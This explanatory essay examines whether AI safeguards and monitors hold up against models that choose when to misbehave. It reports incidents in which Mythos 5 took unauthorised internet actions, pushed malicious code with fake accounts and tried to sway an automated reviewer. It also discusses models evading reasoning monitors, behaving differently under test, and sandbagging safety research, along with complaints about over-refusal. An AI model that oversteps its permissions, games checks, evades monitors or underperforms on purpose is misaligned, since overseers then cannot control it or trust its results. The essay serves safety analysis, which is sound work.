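Safeguards can still work against a strategic model, but only if the evidence for them accounts for the model choosing when to misbehave. Part of Anthropic's case is that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm many times, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If monitors cover 80% of a model's work and catch half of the attempts in that portion, they have a 40% chance of catching any one attempt made at random, and a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of ten. But a strategic model might make only one attempt, in the unmonitored 20%, where monitors would not catch it. Anthropic's argument is good for a model that misbehaves carelessly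 or compulsively, but it gives little assurance about a patient one.

Safeguards can also fail without a clever opponent. According to ai.rud.is, the August report disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological threats that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights another disclosed failure, in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. An overseer that relies on a safeguard should regularly check that it is running, as well as how well it works.

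### Models that recognise tests

The strongest recent evidence of misbehaviour comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it ran seven models through simulated computer networks to measure their hacking skills. It deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

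In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook an unconnected developer's software project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no damage. Some exercises contained mistakes that put the intended solution off limits, so a model could not have solved them as planned without breaking the rules.

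Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly into any column of the review example, because its behaviour seems both adversarial and an accident of training. It was pursuing a task that people had given it, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and the earlier incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of eight other runs that Anthropic examined, the model expected an automated reviewer and tried to influence it. A threat that changes its behaviour to get past a check is an adversary by the usual test, even when it isn't otherwise opposed to the overseer. So an overseer could face adversarial behaviour without a hidden long-term plan behind it, and some defences against strategic models would be useful even if such plans were very rare.

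In October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of what had happened. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that newer models behaved that way far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training might have helped, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

The two explanations for the good test results call for different levels of caution. If training improved the models, they should also behave better in ordinary use, and an overseer can be a little less cautious. If the models recognised the test, their behaviour in ordinary use might not have changed. Repeating the same test won't show which explanation is right, because both predict good results.

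OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, has reported similarly mixed evidence about GPT-6 Astra. After an earlier incident, it built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could get past the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when researchers told them to try. This makes Astra's test result less reassuring, because a model with that ability would be better at passing the test dishonestly. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was evading monitors for aims of its own, and found it less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall.

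A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had connected them to real systems. A model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so an overseer can't assume that behaviour in tests is always the model's best behaviour. It is safer to conclude that a test mostly measures how a model behaves in situations it thinks are like that test.

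### Holding back effort on safety research

A model could also do harm by deliberately underperforming. The first of the nine sabotage routes in Anthropic's pilot report, as METR lists them, is a model that holds back effort across many pieces of safety research. The August 2026 report still treats this as a separate threat, though it argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Such a model may be hard to spot because each weak result looks like an ordinary failure.

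Suppose a model completes 16% of the graded items in research meant to make models more capable, but only 10% in equally difficult safety research. Someone who saw only the safety results would underestimate the model's ability.

The model might be deliberately underperforming to make later models less safe, or because the work conflicts with its ethical values. Either way, the overseer could not rely on its results. Monitors that read the model's reasoning might not help. METR objected in 2025 that a model could act on an aim without stating it explicitly.

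The overseer could instead give the model matched tasks that differ only in whether they are described as safety research, and compare the scores. This would avoid having to interpret the model's reasoning, but it would take a lot of data. The overseer would need about 490 graded items in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the items are independent. A research team would be unlikely to notice that difference in a single project, and it would have to suspect which distinction mattered before it could set up the comparison.

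### Too much caution, or too little

People whose work the safeguards interrupt complain most clearly that developers are too careful. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, for example, had to take their laboratory question to other models. Anthropic made a related argument about the US export controls on Fable 5. If the same help is available elsewhere, even a fairly high chance of malice may not justify what users lose.

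For misalignment, the best argument for relaxing starts from how well current models behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic writing as evhub (2025), thought most current language models were pretty well aligned and that he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. If he was right, most of the effort that goes into guarding against these models is wasted, in the sense that full review wastes 25 units on an aligned agent. Hubinger does not draw that conclusion, because he remains very worried about future models. He also wrote before the incidents of 2026, which are a reason to judge some later models less favourably.

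Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks current practice is too weak. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She also doubts the benchmarks, because training may simply have taught models to do well on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and Cotra thinks they could do more of this. In the long run, she wants technical standards that apply to every company.

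Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do at each level of capability, alongside what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit unconditionally to following the industry recommendations on its own. A developer in that position may take less care than it thinks everyone should, because it expects its competitors to take less.

These complaints are mostly about different safeguards. A company could refuse too many harmless biology questions and also monitor its own agents too little, and fixing one problem would not fix the other. Users see each refusal immediately, while a gap in internal monitoring may go unnoticed for months, so companies will probably face public pressure over refusals sooner.

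Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves. She accepts that investigators will have to leave out some commercially sensitive material. A detailed account of where monitoring fails could also help an attacker or a future model, which is another reason to withhold some details. But investigators could publish how often a monitor missed planted harmful actions without saying which ones it missed, and outsiders would learn far more from that figure than from the word "low".
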